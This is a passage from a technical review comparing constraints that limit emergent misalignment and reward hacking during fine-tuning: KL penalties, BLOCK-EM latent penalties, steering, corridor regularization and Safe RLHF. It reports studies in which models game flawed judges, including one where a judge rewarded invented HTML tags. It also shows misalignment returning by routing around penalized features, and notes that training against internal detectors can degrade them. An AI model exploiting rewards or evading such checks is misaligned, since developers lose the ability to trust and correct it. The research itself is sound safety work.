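With a budget of 1 nat, the model could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million response to only about 9.5 percent. This limit is the same for a correct proof as for instructions for making a weapon, so a tight budget prevents new skills as well as new harmful behavior. It interferes least with tasks the reference model can already do fairly often. Kaczér and colleagues found an arithmetic task that models could not learn under their KL penalty.

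Averaging over prompts makes the trade-off worse. If a developer wants a one-in-a-million skill on every prompt, the average divergence from the reference model is 12.1 nats. An equally rare bad behavior that the trained model shows on only one prompt in a thousand adds about 0.012 nats. A limit low enough to exclude that behavior would exclude almost any substantial change in what the model usually does.

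A developer can keep the constraint from heavily penalizing a skill by changing the reference model. The developer teaches the skill by ordinary fine-tuning, checks the resulting model, and uses it as the reference for later reinforcement learning. The skill then incurs little penalty, but so does any bad behavior that the fine-tuning introduced and the check missed.

### Blocking a few features

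A constraint on a few internal features doesn't penalize every new behavior in this way. BLOCK-EM penalizes 20 latents out of more than 60,000, at a layer whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. Even if the constraint froze 20 directions, 4,076 would remain free at each token, and a change in a random direction would have about 0.5 percent of its squared length in the frozen directions. Unless the task depends on those particular features, the model should have many ways to learn it.

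The experiments are consistent with this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the final task loss rose only modestly as they strengthened the penalty, and the model continued to give the incorrect financial advice it was trained to give. This was a demanding test because the task was a narrow form of misbehavior. They repeated the procedure on two other models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found large reductions in misalignment without a significant loss on the task. One alternative choice of latents reduced misalignment by about 98 percent while performance on the narrow tasks rose by 40 percent relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

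A constraint on only a few directions can still conflict with a task. In the two-variable system, limiting one variable was enough to create a conflict. Nadaf's ablation of a small persona subspace removed the narrow bad advice along with the broader misalignment.

BLOCK-EM's constraint is easy to meet because it leaves some features unconstrained, but this also makes it easy to get around. The penalty may be zero for a model that gives bad financial advice and is otherwise harmless, but it may also be zero for one that produces the broader misbehavior through other features. In that case, the penalty doesn't steer training toward the first model. Covering more features would exclude more of the harmful solutions, and probably more of the useful ones too. LDIFS goes furthest, penalizing movement in every direction at the layers it covers, and has much the same difficulty as a tight KL budget.

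### Choosing the weight during training

Training with a fixed-weight penalty doesn't show whether a model can satisfy the constraint and still perform the task, because it produces a model even when the two are incompatible. The resulting model also isn't guaranteed to satisfy the constraint.

The weight on a KL penalty can give poor control over the result. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. The optimal policy gives that response a probability of 2.2 percent when the weight β is 0.1, and 99.8 percent when β is 0.05. A developer who wanted a probability in between would have to find a β within a narrow range.

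Ramirez and colleagues found a similar problem in a small classification task, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty coefficients covering six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 percent or less, and the six largest raised it to 75 percent or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked.

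They then used a Lagrangian method, their preferred way of adjusting the weight during training. If g is the constrained quantity and ε its limit, the multiplier λ changes after each step according to

λ(q+1) = max(0, λ(q) + η·(g − ε))

where η is a step size. With the same 20 values used as step sizes, 15 runs reached the 70 percent target. At the target, accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 74 percent for the fixed penalty that came closest while satisfying the constraint. Adjusting the multiplier lengthened training by about 5 percent in this experiment and by less than 2 percent in a larger one.

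The multiplier also helps show whether a constraint can be met. In the small problem with a ≤ 1, it rises to 2 and settles there. If we add the contradictory requirement a ≥ 2, then a can settle at 1.5, violating both limits by 0.5, while both multipliers keep growing. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often indicates that training can't satisfy its constraint. They also argue that a stated limit makes compromises easier to see. Changing the permitted rate of unsafe responses openly changes the requirement, while lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning.

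Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. Training then maximizes the average helpfulness R while keeping the average harm score C at or below a threshold d. The Lagrangian is

average of [R − λ·(C − d)]

The algorithm alternates between updating the language model and updating λ. It checks whether the constraint holds using a moving average of recent harm scores. It also keeps a KL penalty against the reference model. Half of this penalty goes into the reward and half into the cost, and the algorithm divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, so the penalty's overall weight stays the same as λ changes. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same alternating scheme for models that also process images.

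The threshold applies to the average harm score, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If harmless responses score −1 and harmful ones score 9, a model that gives a harmful response 10 percent of the time averages zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor called RAD that constrains the distribution of harm scores instead of only their average.

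*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. It adopts the Seldonian framework, a family of algorithms that limit the probability of returning a model that violates a constraint. Unlike a penalty method, which always returns a model, these algorithms may return none if they can't establish that a candidate is safe enough.

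Researchers haven't agreed that adaptive multipliers are the best approach for language models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which can work in principle if the penalty is exact and its weight exceeds the unknown multiplier. SafeDPO, another successor, replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* keeps the model's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

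Ramirez and colleagues point out that in Lagrangian training, the multiplier can oscillate or diverge, small batches give noisy estimates of the violation, and a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. The theorems that guarantee a correct multiplier in convex problems don't generally extend to neural networks.

The method could also constrain internal states, with the average excess in a set of latents as the constrained quantity g. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest, as future work, adapting the strength of their penalty during training. If the multiplier kept growing, that would suggest that the task conflicts with the limit on those latents. However, the multiplier would not show whether training had met the limit by moving the unwanted behavior to other latents.

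## Which kind did better when both were tried on the same problem?

Neither kind of constraint was better in every study. In one, a KL penalty on outputs prevented most emergent misalignment, while a penalty on activations in every direction did almost nothing. In another, a penalty on 20 chosen SAE latents did better than a KL penalty. In a third, a narrow penalty computed from output probabilities also did better than a KL penalty. A fourth study trained models for consistency in outputs and in internal states, with mixed results.

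These results suggest that what a constraint targets matters more than whether it acts on internal states or outputs. But the researchers tested fairly small models, ran many experiments only once, and gave the narrow methods information that the broad ones did not use.

### Five defenses against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues made the widest comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, one of insecure code and the others of bad legal, medical and security advice. They then asked each model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to its training data, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

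They also tested whether each model had learned the narrow behavior in its training data. A company that sells fine-tuning needs a defense that still lets customers teach a model something new.

Three of the defenses were constraints: a KL penalty with weight 0.1, LDIFS with weight 1, and preventative steering with an "evil" persona vector. The other two changed the training text. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, so that training pushes it less toward becoming one. Interleaving mixes safe examples into the harmful data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions. It omits inoculation prompting, which worked less well on this model.

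| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 |
| Preventative steering | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Selected safe examples | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

On average, preventative steering cut misalignment by 97 percent, selected safe examples cut it by 94 percent, and the KL penalty cut it by just over 91 percent. Models trained with the KL penalty gave the fewest incoherent answers, at most 2.3 percent, compared with 11 to 23 percent for models trained without a defense.

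The constraints that worked also suppressed much of the narrow behavior. Models trained with the KL penalty kept about half of it on average. Preventative steering left insecure code almost unchanged but cut bad legal answers from 22.7 to 3.9 percent. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, steering cut bad medical answers from 64.3 to 3.2 percent, while the KL penalty cut them to 37.7 percent. Steering acted on a single internal direction, but it interfered more with the medical task than the KL penalty, which acted on the whole output distribution.

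On the legal data, raising the KL weight lowered both general misalignment and the rate of bad legal answers. At a weight of 0.03, 18.4 percent of general answers were misaligned and 19.6 percent of legal answers were bad. At 0.3, both rates were below 1 percent. The insecure-code data were easier to handle, since a weight of 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0 to 0.5 percent and barely changed the amount of insecure code.

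LDIFS had almost no effect at any of the five weights tested, from 0.01 to 1. It didn't reduce the narrow behavior either, so it probably never restricted training much. This is surprising because even small changes across a whole residual stream should produce a penalty far larger than a typical task loss. The code may scale the distance down, for example by averaging over coordinates. A stronger penalty might have reduced misalignment, but it might also have kept the model from learning the narrow task.

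### Where each constraint got in the way

Kaczér and colleagues also tested the defenses on harmless tasks that require unfamiliar behavior. In one, they redefined the arithmetic symbols, for example by swapping + and × so that 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on three versions of this task. With the KL penalty, models scored 0, 1 and 0 percent, the same as before training. The penalty did not hurt performance when the symbols kept their usual meanings.

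A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of one in a million to the token that is correct under the new rules, and the penalty is 0.1·KL(p‖r). Ideal training raises that token's probability to about 69 percent. If a solution needs ten such tokens, the model will get all ten right only about 2 percent of the time. A penalty that looks mild at each token can therefore prevent a model from learning a task with many steps.

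The KL penalty caused no such problem when models learned to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model matched none of the expected answers exactly. After ordinary fine-tuning it matched 41.6 percent, and after fine-tuning with the KL penalty it matched 44.6 percent. The answers are phrases from the text the model was given, so the reference model may already have given their words fairly high probabilities. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much a KL penalty would hurt in ordinary use.

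Preventative steering did no harm on either of these tasks and improved the Faroese results, but it failed badly in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, with three runs per method.

| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defense | 90.7% |
| With KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 87.7% |
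| With KL penalty, weight 1 | 61.3% |
| With preventative steering, strength 1 | 66.0% |
| With preventative steering, strength 5 | 38.3% |

The difference between the two kinds of training may explain this failure. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on existing answers, while reinforcement learning trains it on answers it writes itself while the evil vector is changing its activations. If the vector spoils those answers, the model has few good ones to learn from.

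### Choosing safe examples

Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by selecting the safe examples they mixed into the training data. For each candidate, they compared how well an aligned model and several misaligned models predicted the answer. If L is the average of −ln p per token, the score is

(L for the misaligned models − L for the aligned model) / (L for the aligned model + ε)

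where ε is a small constant. A high score means that the misaligned models find the answer much less likely than the aligned model does. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues removed them. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the dataset under test.

Adding 5 percent of such examples was enough for the results above, and the models kept all of the narrow behavior. But about 11 to 15 percent of their general answers were incoherent, far more than with the KL penalty. This defense also constrains outputs, since it trains the model to give particular answers. Unlike a KL penalty, it uses examples from outside the task, so it can affect general behavior without directly opposing what the task teaches.

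It is less clear how much the selection helps. In the 7-billion-parameter model, randomly chosen safe examples cut misalignment by about 87 percent, compared with 94 percent for selected ones. In the 32-billion-parameter model, random examples did slightly better on the legal and security data, and selected ones did better on code and medicine.

### Twenty latents against a KL penalty

BLOCK-EM reduced emergent misalignment by 93 percent on average but raised the rate of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared it with KL penalties of weights 0.01 to 1, preventative steering, inoculation prompting and steering after training.

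BLOCK-EM prevented more general misalignment than the other methods at similar levels of narrow performance. For the same reduction in misalignment, the KL penalty usually suppressed more of the narrow behavior and left a higher task loss. These results come from varying the strength of each method and plotting the reduction in misalignment against the narrow behavior that remained. Such curves are more informative than results at a single strength, because almost any penalty can prevent misalignment if it is strong enough to stop the model from learning.

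A method can also appear to reduce misalignment by making answers incoherent, since the judges did not count incoherent answers as misaligned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore repeated the comparison using the sum of the misalignment and incoherence rates, and BLOCK-EM still did better than KL.

But BLOCK-EM used more information than the KL penalty, which needs only the original model. Its latents came from a model trained on bad financial advice, and five of the six test domains were also kinds of bad advice. Some of the 29 test prompts came from the same earlier study as the prompts used to choose the latents.

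Random latents did not work, but the exact selection procedure mattered little. Ustaomeroglu and Qu built 15 other sets of latents by changing the misaligned model they started from or the rules for ranking candidates, and sets of the same size gave similar results. The size of the set and the strength of the penalty mattered much more, and larger sets usually reduced both misalignment and performance on the narrow task. So the steering tests seem to find useful latents reliably, and more than one set of 20 seems to work.

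The best set had 42 latents, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the paper reports two different rises in narrow performance for the same penalty strength, 40 percent in one place and 25 percent in another. Differences between methods that are smaller than this discrepancy may not mean much.

### Estimating a hidden trait from outputs

In the next comparison, the narrow penalty that beat KL was also an output penalty. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that contain no visible sign of it. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt that made it misaligned and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any visible traces of the prompt from the sequences, they trained a "student" copy of the original model on them. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then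 gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 29.6 percent of the time.

Their defense, corridor regularization, uses a fixed set of questions with several possible answers to each. Some answers fit the unwanted trait and others are neutral. Before training, they measure how likely the original model finds each answer under system prompts that induce the trait and under neutral prompts. From the differences, they calculate a weight w for each answer. During training, they compute

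δ = Σ w(i) · (ℓ(i) − ℓ₀(i))

where ℓ(i) is the student's average log-probability per token for answer i, and ℓ₀(i) is the original model's. A positive δ means that the student has moved toward the trait. The penalty is

λ · [max(0, δ − h)² + max(0, −h − δ)²]

so δ can move freely between −h and h. The width h comes from how much the different questions vary in their contributions to the original model's score.

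Corridor regularization is an output-level regularizer by the definitions used here. Liu and colleagues think of the trait as a direction in the student's internal representation, but they estimate it without reading any activations. If training rotated the residual stream without changing any output probability, δ would stay at zero. The method resembles an observer in control theory, which estimates a system's hidden state from its inputs and outputs.

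The comparison with an observer is also limited because corridor regularization has no equations for how training changes the trait. An engineer who knows a linear plant's equations can design an observer whose estimate converges to the true state, if the plant is detectable. Corridor regularization instead takes a weighted sum of the current log-probabilities, with weights fixed before training, and nothing guarantees that this sum will keep tracking the trait.

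Liu and colleagues compared it with five strengths of KL penalty, using three training runs for each. The table shows the average results for three of the five strengths.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on number sequences |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| Corridor regularization | 6.5% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
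| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

With a weight of 2, the KL penalty resulted in a misalignment rate of 9.9 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for corridor regularization, and lowered accuracy by almost nine points. The misalignment rates for both methods varied by about 5 percentage points between runs, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The difference in accuracy is much clearer. However, accuracy here means how well the student reproduces the teacher's number sequences, so a lower score doesn't show that the student got worse at anything else.

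Corridor regularization sometimes reduced accuracy. When Liu and colleagues used it to stop Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from acquiring a teacher's preference for owls, the rate at which the model named owls fell from 17.8 to 0.6 percent, but its accuracy on the number sequences fell by 4.3 points. They couldn't test the defense against misalignment in Llama because misalignment hardly transferred to the model even without a penalty.

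The method can cover more than one trait if a developer knows which traits to look for. In Qwen, a teacher with both traits produced students that named owls 21 percent of the time and gave misaligned answers 43 percent of the time. Adding a corridor for each trait reduced these rates to 1.7 percent and zero.

### Consistency training at both levels

An experiment that compares constraining internal states with constraining outputs should use the same examples and the same goal for both. Consistency training comes close to allowing this. It trains a model to respond the same way when a prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) applies it to two such problems. A sycophantic model changes its answer to agree with the user, and a jailbroken model complies with a harmful request because the user has disguised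 it or added misleading text.

The output version, bias-augmented consistency training, first gives the original model a clean prompt and records its response y. It then trains the model to give that response to altered versions of the prompt, using the loss

L = −Σ ln p(y | x)

where the sum runs over the altered prompts x. For example, a model might receive a factual question on its own, and then the same question with a note that the user believes a wrong answer. Training makes the model's answer to the plain question more likely in both cases.

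The internal version, activation consistency training, uses the same kinds of prompts. It trains the model's residual-stream activations on an altered prompt to match those on the clean one, and does not train the model on a response.

The output and internal versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, according to the summary in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). The output version protected better against jailbreaks. But training against jailbreaks often makes models refuse more harmless requests, and the internal version barely changed how often they did so. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their original intuition about how well training on internals would work was wrong.

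Both versions treat the model's behavior on the clean prompt as correct. If a model already gives a harmful answer to a plain question, the output version will train it to give the same answer elsewhere. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a study by Africa and Mani, which found that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse.

### Does the target matter more than the level?

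The first three comparisons seem to favor narrow constraints, whether on internal states or on outputs. Of the two broad penalties, LDIFS had almost no effect, and KL worked but suppressed much of what the task was meant to teach. BLOCK-EM constrains a small part of the model's behavior through activations, and corridor regularization does so through output probabilities. Both gave a better trade-off than KL.

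The best evidence for this reading comes from experiments that changed the target but kept the level the same. In BLOCK-EM, replacing the chosen latents with random ones removed the benefit. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on the owl preference in Qwen. Without a penalty, students named owls 15.4 percent of the time. A corridor in the owl direction reduced this to 2.0 percent, while one in a random direction at right angles to it reduced it only to 13.0 percent.

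A third corridor, which used a probe built from shuffled animal labels, still reduced the rate to 2.6 percent. The students' drift in the owl direction also fell from 8.3 to 1.9, so the shuffled direction probably overlapped with the correct one. A constraint may therefore work without identifying the trait exactly. That would make targeting easier, but it also means that good results don't show that a developer has found the feature responsible.

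Other results count against the idea that narrow constraints are generally better. The KL penalty is broad and still prevented about nine-tenths of emergent misalignment. Activation consistency training gets its focus from the choice of prompts, not from singling out a harmful direction in the activations it matches, and it reduced sycophancy about as much as the output version did. Preventative steering adds only one vector, yet it removed most of the narrow behavior in the larger Qwen model and ruined reinforcement learning.

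The narrow methods also depend on knowing the problem in advance, and their advantage over a KL penalty may come from that knowledge as much as from how they constrain the model. The penalty could still work better against a problem nobody anticipated.

Even when a problem is known, the internal state to constrain may differ from case to case. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on several harmful datasets and, for each one, found the direction in the model's activations associated with misalignment. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment.

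By contrast, the latents that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found with financial advice also reduced misalignment from training on insecure code. The two studies used different models, and Li and colleagues changed a model that had finished training, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that a target found with one dataset will work with another.

The rankings may also depend on the choice of test questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. The main comparisons of emergent misalignment used only 24 and 29 prompts.

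Most of Kaczér and colleagues' scores also come from single runs. They report both 2.2 and 3.0 percent for the KL penalty on the legal data at the same weight. That difference is small compared with the 25.3 percent without a defense, but about as large as some of the gaps between the successful methods. They also chose the strength of each method after seeing results on the same datasets, which may make the settings look better than they would on new data.

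The effect of a given penalty weight also varies between studies. A KL weight of 0.1 cut misalignment by about 91 percent in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, but a weight of 0.5 cut it by 11 percent in Liu and colleagues' experiment with number sequences. The failure of LDIFS at five weights on one model is therefore weak evidence about broad internal constraints in general. None of the models in these three studies had more than 32 billion parameters, and the KL comparisons for BLOCK-EM and corridor regularization used models with 7 or 8 billion.

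A fairer test would train the same model on the same data with each of four penalties, a broad and a narrow one for internal states and the same for outputs. Both narrow penalties would use the same information about the unwanted behavior. The test would vary the strength of each penalty and compare them where they preserve the same amount of useful learning. Until someone runs such a test, the closest comparison between internal and output constraints comes from consistency training, where the output version resisted jailbreaks better and the internal version interfered less with harmless requests.

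## What happens when training keeps pushing against the constraint?

Both kinds of constraint can fail under continued training. A KL penalty limits how far a model moves from its reference, but the model can still learn to exploit errors in the reward within that limit. BLOCK-EM's penalty on 20 latents stayed close to zero over several passes through the data, yet the misalignment came back. How long a constraint holds seems to depend partly on whether the model can meet the training objective just as easily in another way.

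### Reward over-optimization

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model that only approximates human judgment. If training pushes the score too high, the responses start to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect without paying for human ratings in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to compare 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these comparisons, then trained the language model on a proxy's scores alone.

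The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d·(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. By this formula, the score peaks when ln d = a/b − 1. The whole gain has disappeared by the time d is e times larger, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxies trained on more comparisons allowed higher gold scores.

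Adding a KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off. At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

They also found that the same KL divergence corresponds to different amounts of optimization under different methods. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses by proxy score produces a KL divergence of only about 5.9 nats, while reinforcement learning produced far more for a similar amount of optimization. A KL limit that is safe with one method may therefore be unsafe with another. Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as direct preference optimization.

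### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward is occasionally wrong by a very large amount. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, a model can earn a huge reward while staying almost identical to the reference:

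1. Pick a high threshold t. Under the reference model, the reward exceeds t with some small probability q.
2. Multiply the probabilities of all those responses by one common factor, so that together they now occur with probability c/t.
3. Each of them earns more than t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more.
4. The KL divergence is about (c/t)·ln(c/(t·q)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases.

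The table shows this for c = 10 and two example distributions, a heavy-tailed one with q = 1/t³ and a light-tailed one with q = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every heavy-tailed row and by about 10 in every light-tailed row. With the light tail, the gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less divergence as the responses that produce it get rarer and more extreme. True quality hardly changes in the heavy-tailed case, because the model behaves as before nearly all the time. Tightening the KL limit doesn't help there, since some model within any limit can reach an arbitrarily high average reward.

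The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing. A real language model also has a finite number of possible responses, so its rewards can only be approximately heavy-tailed.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then in theory average true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues looked at two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. Training a model to produce the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

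But Gao and colleagues observed over-optimization, which shouldn't occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In their example, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from average quality, but for the rest it includes an error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest rewards then go mostly to middling responses with large errors, so average quality rises by no more than about one standard deviation, however hard training selects for reward.

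### A stronger penalty on rare responses

As an earlier section showed, a cap on the chi-squared divergence limits rare responses much more tightly than a cap on KL. In the heavy-tailed rows of the table, the chi-squared divergence increases from 10,000 to 1,000,000 while the KL divergence shrinks. If the errors have finite variance, their average can rise by at most their standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A small enough cap on the chi-squared divergence therefore rules out the strategy that gets around a cap on KL.

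Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a penalty of this kind from a definition of reward hacking. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ on the reference model's behavior but can differ by any amount elsewhere. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulator are meant to improve traffic flow. Average speed is a good proxy when everyone drives normally. But cars trained to maximize it blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

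If we measure each gain in standard deviations under the reference model, their bound is

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·(proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))

With a correlation of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 10, a proxy gain of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.69. With a divergence of 100, the proxy gain has to reach 4.4 before the bound guarantees any true gain.

For language models, the chi-squared penalty performed only slightly better than the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward, and the reference model scored 16.37. The trained model scored 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty, and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty, which also gave less variation between runs.

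The choice of penalty mattered more in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Penalizing changes in the controller's doses didn't improve on the reference controller. Penalizing changes in the situations it reached, including the patient's glucose level, cut the loss by about a third. Slightly smaller doses look harmless individually, but over many steps they push glucose far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

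### Newer work on flawed judges

Developers now often use a language model as the judge that supplies the reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a judge that is right about nearly everything its developers are likely to check. Suppose a model gives a bad response one time in a thousand, and those responses are divided evenly among 100 kinds of mistake. The judge correctly scores good responses at 0 but scores bad ones at 1 when they deserve −1. Its average squared error on the model's ordinary responses is only 0.004, but with a KL weight of 0.1, the optimal model gives bad responses 96 percent of the time.

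Having experts check the original model's responses helps surprisingly little if developers correct the judge only for the mistakes the experts happen to see. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that even 70,000 expert labels would very probably leave a model that gives bad responses at least 72 percent of the time. They propose optimizing against the flawed judge first, then asking experts to label the resulting model's responses, with extra weight on the rarer ones. With this method, about 1,540 labels would be enough for 95 percent confidence of correcting every mistake. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, it reduced reward hacking, while labeling the original model's responses did not.

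The KL penalty can't make this correction itself. *GARDO* (2025) points out that in image generators, when two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, only the proxy reward distinguishes them.

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a fixed rule can check the answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested when this is safe. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, with rewards from either a rule or a small language model that could see the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

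| Regularization | Reward from a rule | Reward from a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

With no regularization, training against the judge produced answers full of brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high scores. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but it did not help when the reward came from a rule. Gradient regularization penalizes the size of the reward's gradient, which favors broad regions of high reward over narrow peaks. The idea is that a narrow peak is more likely to come from an error in the judge, although a judge could also be wrong over a broad region.

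Ackermann and colleagues also found that the result depends on the path training takes, not only on the final KL divergence. They periodically replaced the reference model with the current one, a method with the same theoretical optimum as a weaker penalty against the original reference model. On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent under a fixed penalty. No fixed penalty strength matched the method's performance.

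### When the KL penalty stops

A KL penalty can also suppress a behavior without removing its cause. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but the misalignment returned after only a little further training without the penalty.

The toy example used earlier for preventative steering shows how this can happen. Without steering, the task loss for a trait of strength a is ½(a − 3)². A penalty of ½λa² with λ = 9 holds a at 0.3, but the task loss still pulls a upward with a force of 2.7, almost as strong as the 3 it had at the start. The penalty exactly balances this force, so if training continues without the penalty, a moves to 3. A model that looks stable under the penalty may therefore change quickly if a customer fine-tunes it on similar data without the penalty.

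How quickly misalignment appears or disappears can also depend on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A rapid return of misalignment is therefore better evidence when the experiment rules out such differences.

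### BLOCK-EM over several epochs

BLOCK-EM's main results came from one epoch, a single pass through the training data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then trained on the bad financial advice for several epochs and kept the penalty. Misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty strengths. After two epochs with λ = 3,000, about 32 percent of answers to the general questions were misaligned. One epoch without the penalty had produced 40 percent, though on a different learning-rate schedule.

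The penalty stayed near zero throughout. This helps explain why making it stronger didn't solve the problem, because once the chosen latents are within their limits, the penalty has no gradient, whatever the value of λ. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for how the misalignment returned:

- **Feature drift:** the 20 latents no longer represent what they did when training began.
- **Incomplete coverage:** layers 1 to 20 produce the misalignment through other features at layer 20.
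- **Downstream bypass:** layers 21 to 32, which the penalty doesn't reach, learn to produce the misalignment from activations that satisfy it.

To check for feature drift, they measured how accurately the sparse autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations at layer 20, and found that accuracy remained high. They also cite earlier findings that such features change little when a base model becomes a chat model, and consider drift less likely to be the main cause. But the reconstruction test is weak because if two latents exchanged meanings, the autoencoder would reconstruct the activations just as well, while the penalty would now apply to the wrong feature. Training against any internal detector risks making it less accurate.

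The evidence against downstream bypass is stronger. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training, misalignment still returned. Misalignment can therefore return without changes in those layers, although such changes might contribute when the layers aren't frozen.

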